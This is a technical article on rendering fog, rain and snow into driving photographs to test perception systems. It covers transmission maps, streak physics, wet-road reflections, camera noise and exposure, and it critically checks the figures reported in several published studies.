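With A at 218, the van nearly vanishes at 30 m. Chaar and Weidl describe a constant value of 255 as a common choice for white fog. Both vehicles would be easier to see at 255 than at 218, so a detector could pass a test at 255 and still miss the van in slightly greyer fog.

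Most programs estimate A from the photograph. Sakaridis and colleagues used a method based on the dark channel, the lowest of a pixel's red, green and blue values. This value is usually low in clear outdoor pictures but high in haze and bright sky, so the method takes the fog's colour from among the pixels where it is high. A takes the colour of an object instead if the method selects a white wall, which can also have a high value, or if the scene contains no visible sky.

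Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept a refined set of images in which the chosen pixel really was sky. They also required an overcast sky, because sunlit scenes have hard shadows and strong contrast that look wrong under fog. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images met both conditions. The full dataset also includes the other 84%, so a tester who uses all of it tests mostly on images that its makers considered poor simulations.

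To avoid using buildings, Clear2Fog estimates A only from pixels more than 1,000 m away, which are usually sky. On a fine day, this makes the fog blue. The sky is blue because air molecules are much smaller than the wavelength of light and scatter blue light about four times as strongly as red. A fog droplet 10 µm across is 15 to 22 times as wide as the wavelengths of visible light, so it scatters all colours almost equally, and fog in daylight looks white or grey.

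Mohamed and Huang checked this against more than 2,000 real foggy daytime photographs from two datasets. In one dataset, the average red, green and blue values of the atmospheric light were 0.637, 0.637 and 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, they were 0.854, 0.853 and 0.885, a only slightly blue light. Clear2Fog therefore discards the colour of the sky and keeps its brightness. It moves any brightness outside the range from 0.637 to 0.856 to the nearest end of that range, then uses the resulting value for all three colours.

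This removes the blue tint, but the limits are too narrow for a test that should cover all daytime fog. They are the averages of the two datasets (163 and 218 on a scale of 255, the first two rows of the table above), so many real photographs must lie outside them. A tester can run several values across and beyond this range to see which vehicles disappear at each. People preferred Clear2Fog's pictures to an older method's in 93% of comparisons, but its atmospheric light did not clearly improve object detection in real fog.

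Von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann argue in *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images for Enhanced CNN Training* that real fog affects each wavelength differently, and they calculate a separate α for red, green and blue from the droplet size. This is more exact, but for 10 µm droplets the three values should differ by only a few per cent. In fog with 100 m visibility, a 3% difference changes t at 50 m from 0.223 to 0.213, which shifts most pixels by less than two levels. Tinting A blue has a far larger effect. Separate coefficients are more useful for haze, whose particles are smaller.

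### Blending and inspecting

The blend takes a few operations per pixel. Consider a pixel on a reddish car, with red, green and blue values of 90, 60 and 50. The car is at a depth of 40 m, and the pixel is 600 columns to the right of the image centre and 100 rows below it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the light travels 46.8 m to the camera. At a visibility of 100 m, t is 0.25, and with A at 200 the pixel's values become 173, 166 and 163. The equation applies to amounts of light, so the program should convert stored pixel values to linear light before blending.

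Errors are easier to see in the transmission map than in the foggy pictures, so it helps to view the map first, as a grey image. The sky should be black, and the road should darken smoothly towards the horizon. Posters, shadows and lane markings should not show up, since they are at the same distance as the surface around them. Car windows are worth checking closely, because the estimated distance may be to whatever is behind the glass.

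Von Bernuth and colleagues found that even tiny errors in the distance map left clearly visible bright or dark spots in the fog. They also ran a detector on 468 KITTI photographs with increasing amounts of fog and snow, and its average precision fell from 70.5% to 3.7%. How much the spots contributed cannot be determined from that drop alone. A tester could measure their effect by adding the same fog to simulator images twice, once with exact distances and once with estimated ones, and comparing the scores.

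The tester can also check the fog without access to the program that made it. The tester measures the contrast between two neighbouring surfaces at the same distance d, such as a car and the road under it, in both the foggy and the clear image. The foggy contrast divided by the clear contrast is t, and −ln(t)/d gives α. The tester then repeats this with a pair at a different distance. The fog follows the equation if both pairs give the same α. If they give the same t instead, the fog was blended in uniformly, regardless of distance.

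### The fog in "Lost in Fog"

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points, and writes a short explanation such as "slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight alterations: four levels of random noise, one darker image, one brighter image, and two levels of fog.

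They attribute the fog to a standard atmospheric scattering model and call it physics-based. They use coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, which they say approximate visibilities of 500 m and 100 m. If these were values of α per metre, the visibilities would be 10 m and 4 m. The cameras would then show nothing beyond 8 m in the denser fog, yet the driving model's average path error rose only from 2.00 m to 2.09 m. Driving straight on at a constant speed gave an error of 6.32 m, so the cameras must have shown much more than 8 m of road.

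Changing the unit of length does not solve the problem, because visibility is inversely proportional to α. If 0.3 means 500 m, 0.7 must mean 214 m. The coefficients could instead be the share of fog colour in a uniform blend, which would make t 0.7 in the thin fog and 0.3 in the thick fog at every distance. The stated visibilities would then be right for objects about 60 m away in the thin fog and 40 m away in the thick fog. The paper mentions no depth map or other source of distance for the fog, so it is unclear whether the fog varied with distance.

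The results for fog, with the mildest noise for comparison, were:

| Condition | Average path error | Explanation changed | Path moved by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Mildest noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

The 5 m in the last column is a combined distance over all 64 points (the square root of the summed squares), so a path that shifts by 63 cm at every point already reaches it. Light fog also moved no more paths than noise did, and that noise barely changed the average error, so part of the effect may be the model's sensitivity to any small change in its input.

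A changed explanation was a useful warning that the path had changed too. In light fog, paths moved 13.5 times as far on average when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, and in heavy fog 4.5 times as far. But changed explanations flagged only 60% of the large path changes in heavy fog, compared with 77% in light fog. The check also requires a clean copy of the same scene, which a car on the road doesn't have.

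These comparisons are still useful regardless of what fog the images represented, because the model received the same altered images throughout. They can't show whether Alpamayo R1 is safe at a visibility of 100 m.

### Where the image equation fails

Even with perfect inputs, the equation assumes that fog and daylight are uniform and that light either travels straight to the camera or is lost on the way.

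Sakaridis and colleagues call uniform fog a strong assumption, but they expect the images to be a good substitute for real fog if the transmission is accurate. This can fail in patchy fog. Suppose the first 40 m of road has thin fog with an α of 0.01 and the next 10 m has dense fog with an α of 0.11. A car at 50 m has a t of 0.22, the same as in uniform fog with 100 m visibility. A car at 30 m, in front of the dense fog, has a t of 0.74 instead of 0.41. A test that uses only the average density would make the nearer car much too faint.

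Patchy fog can be simulated by letting α vary in space and adding it up along each line of sight. Mohamed and Huang describe an earlier method, FoHIS, that does this with three-dimensional random noise and also varies the fog density with height. This avoids the error in ImageNet-C's cloud texture but needs more computation than uniform fog. The tester also has to choose the size and strength of the patches, which can't be estimated from a visibility reading.

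Uneven lighting is a more serious problem. A single value of A is generally valid only by day, and even then a sunny photograph keeps its sharp shadows after the program adds fog. In simulated fog with 100 m visibility, a shadow 10 m away keeps 74% of its contrast, whereas real fog would have scattered the sunlight and softened the shadow. Using only overcast photographs avoids the shadow problem. Mohamed and Huang suggest removing the shadows instead, but leave that to future work.

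At night, the fog in front of the car gets much of its light from the car's own headlamps. That light weakens as it spreads out and as it crosses the fog in both directions, so most of the glare comes from close by. If the lamps sit beside the camera and light the view from 2 m onwards, in fog with 100 m visibility over 90% of the glare in front of a distant object comes from the first 10 m, compared with 26% in daylight. A pedestrian at 10 m is therefore behind almost as much glare as a car at 80 m, but the daylight equation puts most of the glare beyond the pedestrian. Street lamps and oncoming headlamps also light parts of the fog, and a single value of A cannot represent this uneven lighting. Researchers who remove haze from night photographs use models in which the light varies across the scene, and simulating fog at night requires the same kind of model.

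The equation also treats light as lost once a droplet deflects it, but droplets deflect much of the light only slightly, and some still reaches the lens from a slightly different direction. Brake lights and traffic lights therefore have a glow around them in real fog, while the equation only makes them dimmer. The average number of deflections on a straight path is αd, which reaches 3 at the visibility distance, so repeated scattering becomes important well before an object disappears. It matters less for large matt surfaces in even daylight, where light from the surroundings largely replaces the light scattered away from one part of the view.

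Simulating light in fog properly means following it in every direction. One method solves the radiative transfer equation, which tracks how much light travels each way at each point in the fog. Mohamed and Huang consider it physically comprehensive but rejected it because it takes a lot of memory and time. Von Bernuth and colleagues mention Monte Carlo rendering, which sends many random rays per pixel through the fog and can produce images that look virtually real. Both methods also require the positions of the lamps and the way surfaces reflect their light, which an ordinary photograph with a distance map doesn't contain. A full-size fog chamber avoids the calculation by using real fog and vehicles under any lighting, but von Bernuth and colleagues note that it can't reproduce moving traffic.

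## Rendering rain and snow in camera images

A program can render fog with one equation per pixel, but raindrops close to the camera leave separate streaks, so for rain it has to place each drop, track it during the exposure and calculate how bright it looks. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) did this for driving photographs in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* and described their program as the first physical method that lets the user set the amount of rain. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) added a learned method for making scenes look wet and ran more tests in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*.

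The program needs a clear photograph, the distance at each pixel, the camera's calibration and exposure time, the car's speed and a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. It draws nearby drops one by one and treats distant ones as thin fog.

### Drop sizes and speeds

The rainfall rate R determines how many drops of each size are in the air. Halder and colleagues use the Marshall–Palmer distribution, which describes rain measured in Ottawa:

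N(D) = 8,000 · exp(−ΛD), with Λ = 4.1 · R^(−0.21)

D is the drop diameter in millimetres, and N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre for each millimetre of diameter. When the rain rate rises from 10 to 50 mm per hour, the total increases from about 3,200 to 4,400 drops per cubic metre, but the number wider than 2 mm increases from 20 to 120. Large drops also fall faster than small ones, so a tool that only adds more of the same streaks does not reproduce the changes in drop size and speed.

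Drop sizes vary from one rainfall to another. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) fits its drop sizes to a different set of measurements. At 8.5 mm per hour, it has 1,190 drops per cubic metre with an average diameter of 0.81 mm, while Marshall–Palmer gives about 3,100 with an average of 0.38 mm. Drops wider than 2 mm leave the most visible streaks, and *GSRAIN* has about 2 of them per cubic metre, compared with about 16 for Marshall–Palmer. Two programs set to the same rainfall rate can therefore draw very different rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports a related problem with artificial rain on a test track, which varied from place to place under a single nominal setting.

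A tester can check a drop model by calculating the rainfall rate it implies. For N drops per cubic metre, with diameter D in millimetres and speed V in metres per second, the rate in mm per hour should equal 0.0036 · (π/6) · N · (average of D³V). For Wang and colleagues' settings of 1.2, 8.5 and 12 mm per hour, their published drop sizes and speeds give about 0.8, 6.6 and 11. The simulated rain is thus somewhat lighter than labelled, and the gap is largest in proportion at the lowest setting.

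### The length and width of a streak

A camera with a focal length of f pixels shows an object of size s at distance d as f·s/d pixels. During an exposure of T seconds, a drop falls a distance VT, so its streak has

length = f·V·T/d and width = f·D/d

A 2 mm raindrop falling at about 6.5 m/s, 5 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, leaves a streak 13 pixels long at an exposure of 10 ms and 1.3 pixels long at 1 ms. The streak is 0.4 pixels wide at both exposures. Estimates of the fall speed vary a little, and Wang and colleagues' fit gives 5.7 m/s, which shortens the 13-pixel streak to 11 or 12 pixels.

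A streak's length divided by its width is VT/D, where V is the drop's fall speed, T is the exposure time and D is the drop's diameter. Distance and focal length cancel out, so the proportions of a painted streak imply an exposure time. A streak 20 pixels long and 1 pixel wide implies about 5 ms for a 1 mm drop and 9 ms for a 4 mm drop. If the photograph's exposure was 1 ms, the streak is at least five times too long. This check works for sharp streaks, but drops very close to the lens are out of focus and look wider.

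The exposure also determines how solid the streak looks. The 2 mm drop covers any one point for only D/V seconds, or 0.3 ms. Wang and colleagues set the opacity of a streak to this time divided by the exposure, so a longer exposure makes the streak longer and fainter:

| Exposure | Used for | Streak length at 5 m | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | Example above | 1.3 pixels | 31% |
| 2 ms | KITTI, by Halder and colleagues | 2.6 pixels | 15% |
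| 5 ms | Cityscapes, by Halder and colleagues | 6.5 pixels | 6% |
| 10 ms | Example above | 13 pixels | 3% |
| 16.7 ms | Default for snow, by von Bernuth and colleagues | 22 pixels | 2% |
| 50 ms | Wang and colleagues | 65 pixels | 0.6% |

Suppose the drop has a brightness of 200 and the background 60. With a 10 ms exposure, the streak is only 4 levels brighter than the background. At a distance of 5 m, the difference is less than 2 levels because the streak fills less than half the width of a pixel. Strong white streaks appear in a daytime picture only if the exposure is short or the sky is far brighter than the camera can record.

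The 50 ms exposure used to render the rain is unlikely to match the exposure of the original photographs. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 cm in that time, which would blur a signpost 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side across 22 pixels. If the signpost is sharp, the photograph's exposure was much shorter and the rendered streaks are too long.

The car's speed tilts the streaks too. At 50 km/h the car moves 14 cm in 10 ms, so a drop 5 m ahead and 1 m to the right shifts about 6 pixels outwards in the image while falling 13 pixels. Streaks with the same slant across the whole image match what a camera on a parked car would record in a crosswind. Halder and colleagues used the car's speed from GPS where it was available. For single photographs they chose a random speed, up to 50 km/h for Cityscapes and 100 km/h for KITTI.

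Garg and Nayar, in *When Does a Camera See Rain?*, showed that a suitable exposure time and depth of field can reduce or even remove the visible rain without altering the scene. Two cameras on one car may therefore record the same rain differently, so a tester needs each camera's settings. Halder and colleagues had no calibration for Cityscapes, so they assumed an exposure time of 5 ms.

### Brightness and distant rain

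A raindrop acts as a lens with a field of view of about 165°, compared with 70–100° for a typical camera, so much of its light comes from parts of the scene outside the photograph. Halder and colleagues estimate those parts by stretching the photograph into a rough map of the light from all directions. They then add the average of the part of the map that the drop faces, weighted at 94% for refracted light, to the average of the whole map, weighted at 6% for reflected light.

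The program scales a picture of a streak by this average. It picks the picture from a library of 20 streaks, each with 10 patterns of wobble, and stretches it between the drop's start and end points. It then blurs the streak as if the lens were focused at 6 m and blends it into the photograph. The streaks show up mainly against dark backgrounds, as in photographs of real rain. The light estimate is less reliable when the photograph shows very little sky or a lot of it.

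Drops that cover less than a pixel become part of the haze. With the camera above, a 2 mm drop covers less than a pixel beyond 2 m, so the program would not draw the streak in the 5 m example. For KITTI's camera in rain of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more. Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp division between streaks and haze is artificial, but drawing every drop would take too long. Even with the division, one Cityscapes image at 100 mm per hour took about two minutes on a single processor core, so all 2,995 images would take more than four days.

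The haze follows the image equation with α = 0.312 · R^0.67. Neither paper states the unit of distance, but it must be the kilometre, because α at 10 mm per hour is then 0.0015 per metre, close to the 0.0016 that Haider and colleagues' formulas gave for the same rain. If a tester enters the distance in metres, the visibility in that rain comes out as 2 m. In kilometres, the formula gives a visibility of about 700 m at 50 mm per hour and 280 m at 200 mm per hour. Even at 200 mm per hour, a car 50 m away keeps 58% of its contrast.

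Finally, the program restores the photograph's original average brightness, because a real camera would compensate for the darker scene. Cameras often do this by using a longer exposure, which would also lengthen the streaks, but the program leaves the exposure at 2 or 5 ms.

### How realistic the rain looks

The road still looks dry when only falling drops are rendered. To make it look wet, Tremblay and colleagues trained CycleGAN, an image converter similar to DeepRoad's, on 19,685 clear and 5,419 rainy photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset. They used the converted images both alone and with rendered rain streaks added.

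Sixty-seven people rated how realistic the rain looked in 42 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs scored 0.77, learned images 0.68, learned images combined with physics-based rain 0.52, and physics-based rain alone 0.44. Three older kinds of simulated rain scored 0.30 or less. In the 2019 study, 35 people had rated physics-based rain 0.57 and real rain 0.78.

People therefore preferred the images without controlled rainfall, so a tester who relied on realism scores alone would choose the method that can't set the rainfall rate. The preferred images also contained physical errors, such as the reflection of a pole that did not exist. CycleGAN also blurred the whole picture, because many of its rainy training photographs had drops on the lens and it could not separate them from the scene. When the researchers asked which features had influenced the ratings, people named falling rain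 and wetness for the real photographs. The learned images had wetness but hardly any falling rain, while the physics-based images had falling rain but hardly any wetness.

### Losses in simulated rain

These results date from 2019 and 2020 and apply to networks of that time.

Halder and colleagues ran six object detectors on KITTI photographs with simulated rain and summarized the loss in performance as about 15%. At 200 mm per hour, every detector lost at least 12% of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25–30%. They note that rain above 200 mm per hour usually lasts only a few minutes outside the tropics. Detection fell steadily as simulated fog thickened but erratically in rain, because the effect of rain depends on which objects the streaks cover. A tester should therefore render each rainfall rate several times with different random drops.

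The performance of networks that label every pixel fell by almost 60% in strong rain. ESPNet was among the best three in clear weather, but its performance fell by 85% at 200 mm per hour, where it ranked last. The rain often looked slight to the eye, so the fine pattern of streaks may have affected the networks more than the loss of visibility did. Testing them on images with only haze or only streaks would help check this.

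Tremblay and colleagues also tested networks that estimate distance, and reported a sixfold rise in error in their summary. Physics-based rain alone tripled the error at 200 mm per hour. Adding the learned wet look at the same rainfall rate raised the error by another 80–100%, which would bring the total to about six times the original error. A tester who quotes the sixfold figure as the effect of falling rain would overstate that effect by a factor of two.

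### Results in real rain

Tremblay and colleagues then used real rainy photographs from nuScenes, after checking the dataset's weather labels against historical weather records. They tested one network for each task, first with its original training and then after further training on simulated rain. They also tried removing the rain from the image before running the original network. Higher scores are better for detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel), and lower ones for distance error:

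| Method | Detection, clear / rain | Segmentation, clear / rain | Distance error, clear / rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 32.5 / 16.3 | 40.8 / 18.7 | 2.96 / 3.53 |
| Trained on physics-based rain | 33.5 / 19.7 | 39.0 / 25.6 | 3.15 / 3.54 |
| Trained on the learned wet look | 32.3 / 18.1 | – | 2.89 / 3.40 |
| Trained on both combined | 30.6 / 19.7 | – | 3.01 / 3.29 |
| Rain removed first | 32.6 / 18.3 | – | 2.25 / 3.09 |

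The real photographs are dark and have blurred drops on the lens but show no falling rain, yet detection halved. The same detector lost 41% in simulated rain of 200 mm per hour, which is almost certainly far heavier than the rain in the photographs. Most of the real loss must therefore have come from something other than falling drops. Some of it may not be due to weather, since the clear and rainy photographs come from different drives and the rainy ones cover only 15 scenes.

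For segmentation, the loss of 54% in real rain is close to the simulated loss of almost 60%. This agreement does not validate the simulated streaks, because the real photographs contain none. It is also based on only 25 clear and 25 rainy images. The distance error rose by 19% in real rain, far less than in the simulated storm. Without the real rainfall rate, we cannot tell whether the simulation exaggerates the error or the real rain was light.

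Further training on physics-based rain raised the detection score in real rain by 3.4 points, about a fifth of the points lost to the rain. The gain from such training was 10.6 points on simulated rain of 200 mm per hour. In 2019, Halder and colleagues had found a smaller gain in real rain with another detector, from 10.1 to 11.6. Training on simulated streaks thus helped somewhat in photographs without visible streaks, perhaps because the networks learned to rely less on fine detail. Rendered rain is therefore useful for training, but these gains don't show that a failure in rendered rain predicts one in real rain.

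### Falling snow

Von Bernuth and colleagues render snow in a similar way. They start from a snowfall rate R in millimetres of water per hour and calculate the mass of snow in each cubic metre of air, which is 0.47R grams for ordinary snow and 0.30R grams for dense snow. They divide this by the average mass of a flake to get the number of flakes.

The paper gives that mass as 0.2 g, probably a misprint for 0.2 mg. A 0.2 g flake would melt into a drop 7 mm wide, which is very rare even among raindrops. Ordinary snow falling at 1 mm per hour would contain only about two flakes of that mass per cubic metre, compared with about 2,350 if each weighed 0.2 mg.

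The flake diameters follow an exponential curve like the one for rain. In the meteorological studies behind this curve, the diameter is that of the drop a flake melts into. These drops average 0.44 mm across at a precipitation rate of 1 mm per hour. A program that uses this diameter as the width of the flake itself, as the paper describes, would draw the flakes much too small. Anyone who reimplements the method should compare the rendered sizes with photographs.

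Each flake is a textured rectangle, or three crossed rectangles for the thick flakes of heavy snow. Gravity, wind, the car's speed and random turbulence determine how it moves. The program creates motion blur by drawing the scene at 30 moments within the exposure and averaging the images. At a fall speed of 1 m/s and the default exposure of 16.7 ms, a flake falls less than 2 cm while a car at 50 km/h moves 23 cm, so the blur comes mostly from the car's motion.

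The program also places every pixel of the photograph at its estimated distance, so a flake 20 m away passes behind a car at 10 m. Tremblay and colleagues draw their streaks without checking whether anything in the scene would hide them, though they suggest using the distance map to remove streaks that belong behind an object or below the ground. Skipping this check matters less for rain, because nearly all the drops they draw are within 4 m of the camera.

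Von Bernuth and colleagues matched their simulated snow to real snow by eye, adjusting the fall speed, crosswind and flake size. Because their detector test varied snow and fog together, it is unclear how much the flakes alone reduce precision, though they attribute most of the loss to the fog.

### Wet roads, settled snow and daylight

Falling particles are the easiest part of bad weather to add to a photograph, but a wet road may matter more to a detector. Water reflects little light when seen from above and a great deal at a shallow angle. A common approximation for the reflected share is

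F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − cos θ)⁵

where θ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, and F₀ is about 0.02 for water. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, a puddle 3 m ahead reflects 7% of the light. At 10 m the share is 46%, and at 30 m it is 78%. The distant road therefore shows the sky and upside-down vehicles where a dry road would show grey asphalt and lane markings. A detector might report a reflected car as a real one or lose a marking in the glare, and streaks on a dry road can't reveal either failure.

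Halder and colleagues' program also doesn't simulate splashes, puddles, drops on the lens or spray from other vehicles' tyres. Lens drops and tyre spray need models of their own. Hard shadows in a sunny photograph also remain, as they do under simulated fog.

Snow on the ground changes the scene even more by hiding lane markings and kerbs and altering the outlines of parked cars. Von Bernuth and colleagues add only falling flakes. They mention an earlier shortcut that whitens every pixel closer to the camera than the pixel above it, and call the results interesting but unrealistic. The rule whitens surfaces that slope away from the camera, so it would cover the whole road evenly, without the wheel tracks that traffic leaves.

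### Rain in reconstructed scenes

Recent programs add rain to a three-dimensional copy of the scene made with Gaussian splatting. This method represents a place as many soft, coloured ellipsoids fitted to photographs from many positions. A computer can then draw the scene, including the rain, from new viewpoints, so the rain stays consistent between cameras and frames.

*RainyGS* (Dai, Ni and colleagues, 2025) adds the physics of water on the ground. Its program makes a height map of the road and solves the shallow-water equations, which track the depth and sideways flow of a thin layer of water. A drop that lands on the road adds its volume to the water there and starts a ripple, while a drop that hits an obstacle above the road disappears. The program then draws splashes and uses the reflection formula above to mix the reflected scene with the road under the water. The program takes 0.032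 seconds per frame, compared with 1.9 seconds with full ray tracing of the water.

The method is fast because it looks up reflections in the image already rendered, so a puddle can't reflect a street lamp above the top of the frame or the hidden side of a car. Puddles may also form in the wrong places. Rain at 10 mm per hour delivers only a centimetre of water in an hour, so centimetre errors in the reconstructed road can change where it collects. Dai and colleagues let the user choose the density and speed of the drops but don't tie them to a rainfall rate, and they report no test of a perception system.

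*IGSW* (2026) changes the daylight in a scene by separating the colour and orientation of each surface, which stay the same in all weather, from the light falling on it. A car's paint and shape can therefore stay constant while the light changes, but the method learns rainy or snowy light from images edited by another program instead of calculating it from the sky. A filter limits the structural errors that those images would bring into the scene.

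Wang and colleagues combine measured drop sizes with a wet appearance learned from only 161 clear and 161 rainy images. They tested the driving model UniAD in simulated traffic. When another car cut in, UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and in rain of 1.2 mm per hour, but crashed at 8.5 and 12 mm per hour. Even in clear weather it had come within 0.11 seconds of a collision, so a very small disturbance could have caused the crashes. UniAD never crashed behind a stationary car, and its safety margin there did not shrink steadily as the rain increased.

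They also tested two newer detectors, YOLOv10n and YOLO26n, at two junctions. Both detectors' confidence in a nearby pale car stayed at about 0.85 at every rainfall setting. For a darker car further away, it fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.4 at 12 mm per hour, where YOLO26n also mistook the car for a truck. The rainfall setting changes only the streaks and the haze, so these presumably caused the decline. But the streaks are based on the assumed 50 ms exposure, and the haze is made of ellipsoids with a fixed opacity of 5% instead of being calculated from α. By the formula for distant rain, 12 mm per hour should remove only about 10% of the light from a car 60 m away. A tester should measure the contrast that the simulated haze leaves at that distance before attributing the lower confidence to rain.

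## Modelling the camera: exposure, noise, night light and water on the lens

Real fog and rain change the light before it reaches the lens. Programs that add weather to photographs do so after the camera has processed the picture, so the picture keeps the exposure and noise of a clear day, however thick the added fog.

### The order of operations

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SynFog*, describe the whole chain from scene to picture as

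I = P(S(O(L)) + n)

where L is the light from the foggy scene, O is the lens, S is the sensor, n is noise and P is the processing inside the camera. The lens focuses the light and dims it towards the corners, so in their model a point 30° off centre gets 56% as much light as the middle. Each pixel of the sensor collects electric charge, which an amplifier multiplies by a gain and a converter turns into a number. The processor then subtracts the sensor's black level, balances the colours and applies a tone curve, which raises dark values so that the picture looks natural on a screen.

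Becker and colleagues advise anyone who combines several image effects to state their order, because applying the same effects in a different order can visibly change their appearance and strength.

### Blending in linear light

The image equation, I = J·t + A(1 − t), adds amounts of light, but the pixel values in an ordinary photograph are no longer proportional to light. Except for very dark values, the standard sRGB tone curve turns a linear brightness L between 0 and 1 into

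v = 1.055 · L^(1/2.4) − 0.055

Take two surfaces with linear brightness 0.1 and 0.2, in fog with t = 0.5 and A = 0.8. The two possible orders give:

| Order | Darker surface | Lighter surface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend the light, then apply the curve | 0.701 | 0.735 | 0.034 |
| Apply the curve, then blend | 0.628 | 0.695 | 0.068 |

The second order leaves twice the contrast. In fog with 100 m visibility, t is 0.5 at 23 m. The correct order would leave a difference of 0.068 at that distance only if the visibility were about 260 m. A detector could therefore pass a test labelled 100 m on pictures with the contrast of much thinner fog.

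The error can be larger for dark objects. Suppose a photograph stores a car as 40, the road as 100 and the fog as 200, on a scale of 255. At a t of 0.22, blending these values directly, which is correct only if they are proportional to the amount of light, leaves a difference of 13 levels between car and road. Converting them to amounts of light before blending leaves a difference of 4.

The correction takes almost no work if the tester knows the camera's tone curve. Many cameras use their own curve, and some vary it across the picture. To check a curve, the tester can photograph a still scene at two exposure times, one twice as long as the other. After conversion to linear light, each pixel's value should be twice as high in the longer exposure, except where it is close to black or white. Raw recordings avoid the problem because they store the sensor's output before the tone curve is applied.

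### Why fog makes pictures noisier

Light arrives as separate photons, so the charge in a pixel varies at random even when the scene is constant. This is shot noise, and its typical size is the square root of the number of electrons collected. Fog adds light, and therefore noise, while it reduces the contrast. If a pixel of linear brightness 1 holds 10,000 electrons, the two surfaces above give:

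| Condition | Electrons, darker / lighter surface | Difference | Noise on the lighter surface | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 / 2,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 22 |
| Fog, t = 0.5 | 4,500 / 5,000 | 500 | 71 | 7 |
| Fog, t = 0.1 | 7,300 / 7,400 | 100 | 86 | 1.2 |

A program that blends fog into a clear photograph multiplies both the contrast and the photograph's noise by t, so their ratio stays at 22 in any fog, apart from rounding errors. A distant car becomes a faint but clean outline, which a network can learn to amplify. In real fog, the network would amplify the noise as well. This matters most for small objects, which cover too few pixels for the noise to average out.

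Xie and colleagues found this effect in a real foggy photograph. When they stretched the contrast region by region, the noise was stronger where the fog was denser.

A tester can add the missing noise after blending in linear light and before applying the tone curve. The variance to add is the number of electrons in the foggy pixel minus t² times the number in the clear one. For the lighter surface at t = 0.1, that is 7,400 − 20, so nearly all the noise must be added. To find how many electrons correspond to a pixel value, the tester can photograph an evenly lit grey card at several exposures and measure how the noise rises with brightness.

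### SynFog and its test on real images

To make the SynFog dataset, Xie and colleagues built 500 virtual street scenes and simulated each step from the light sources to the final image file. They traced light through the fog, including repeated scattering, using a formula in which a droplet scatters nearly 3,000 times as much light straight ahead as straight back. The camera simulator ISETCam then added the effects of the lens, noise and image processing, using sensor settings measured on a mobile phone. Each scene has a clear version and foggy versions with 600, 300 and 150 m visibility, both in daylight alone and with street lamps and vehicle lights added.

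The researchers tested the method in a glass box 1.5 m long, lined with black cloth and lit by light bars. They filled it with mist until a colour chart inside disappeared, then photographed the chart every second as the mist cleared and measured the density with a laser. As the fog thickened, the colours in their simulation changed as they did in the photographs, but the colours from the simple image equation did not. That equation assumes even daylight, which the box did not have, so the result supports the new method more for lamplight than for an overcast road.

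Their test on real roads was indirect. They trained networks to remove fog from pictures, applied them to two sets of real foggy photographs and ran a detector, YOLOv8, on the results. The detector's mAP, in per cent, was:

| Defogging network | Training images | Foggy Zurich | Seeing Through Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| DehazeFormer | SynFog | 69.7 | 55.3 |
| DehazeFormer | SynFog scenes with simple fog | 59.7 | 55.3 |
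| DehazeFormer | Foggy Cityscapes | 67.9 | 54.9 |
| AECR-Net | SynFog | 71.5 | 55.5 |
| AECR-Net | SynFog without noise | 69.5 | 54.7 |
| AECR-Net | Foggy Cityscapes | 69.7 | 54.8 |

On the same scenes, full simulation beat simple fog by 10 points on one set and tied on the other. The image equation alone can't explain the 10 points, since Foggy Cityscapes also uses it and scored 67.9. With AECR-Net, full simulation loses its advantage over Foggy Cityscapes when the noise is removed, though Foggy Cityscapes has different scenes and over six times as many training pairs. Adding noise also takes far less computation than tracing light paths, so it is the first thing to try.

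As with rendered rain, better training results don't show that a detector that fails on a SynFog picture would also fail in the same real fog.

### Automatic exposure

Bright fog fills much of a daytime picture, so the camera usually shortens its exposure. If it cuts the exposure to 40%, the pixels that image the two surfaces at t = 0.5 collect 1,800 and 2,000 electrons. The difference falls from 7 to 4.5 times the noise, and from 9 to 6 levels in the finished picture. A simulation that keeps the clear-weather exposure therefore makes the surfaces too easy to distinguish.

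Under dark rain clouds the exposure lengthens instead, and moving objects blur. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 30 ms, a cyclist crossing the road 20 m ahead at 5 m/s blurs across 7 or 8 pixels. *VisionSIM* (2026) notes that robotics simulators typically produce sharp, noise-free images where a real camera might record heavy motion blur.

A camera also takes time to adjust its exposure. When a car leaves a tunnel and enters bright fog, its camera may record several nearly white frames, and the detector can lose every object it was tracking. Only a test on a sequence of frames can reveal this failure.

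Changing the exposure of a finished picture repeats the tone-curve error. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) imitates overexposure by blurring the image slightly and multiplying its values by up to 4. At a factor of 4, a road stored as 100 reaches the maximum of 255, but a camera with the sRGB curve and four times the exposure would store it as 189. The tester also sets the noise strength directly instead of deriving it from the exposure.

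### Lamps and glare at night

A headlamp can be a hundred times brighter than the sensor can record, but a finished photograph stores it as white, with a brightness of 1. In real fog, 5% of that lamp's light still gets through at the visibility distance. This is five times the sensor's maximum, so the lamp stays white. A program that adds fog to the photograph starts from the stored brightness of 1 instead. With a dim night fog of A = 0.1, it turns the lamp into a grey spot with a pixel value of 106 against a background of 87. The detector may then miss an oncoming car whose lights would be obvious in real fog.

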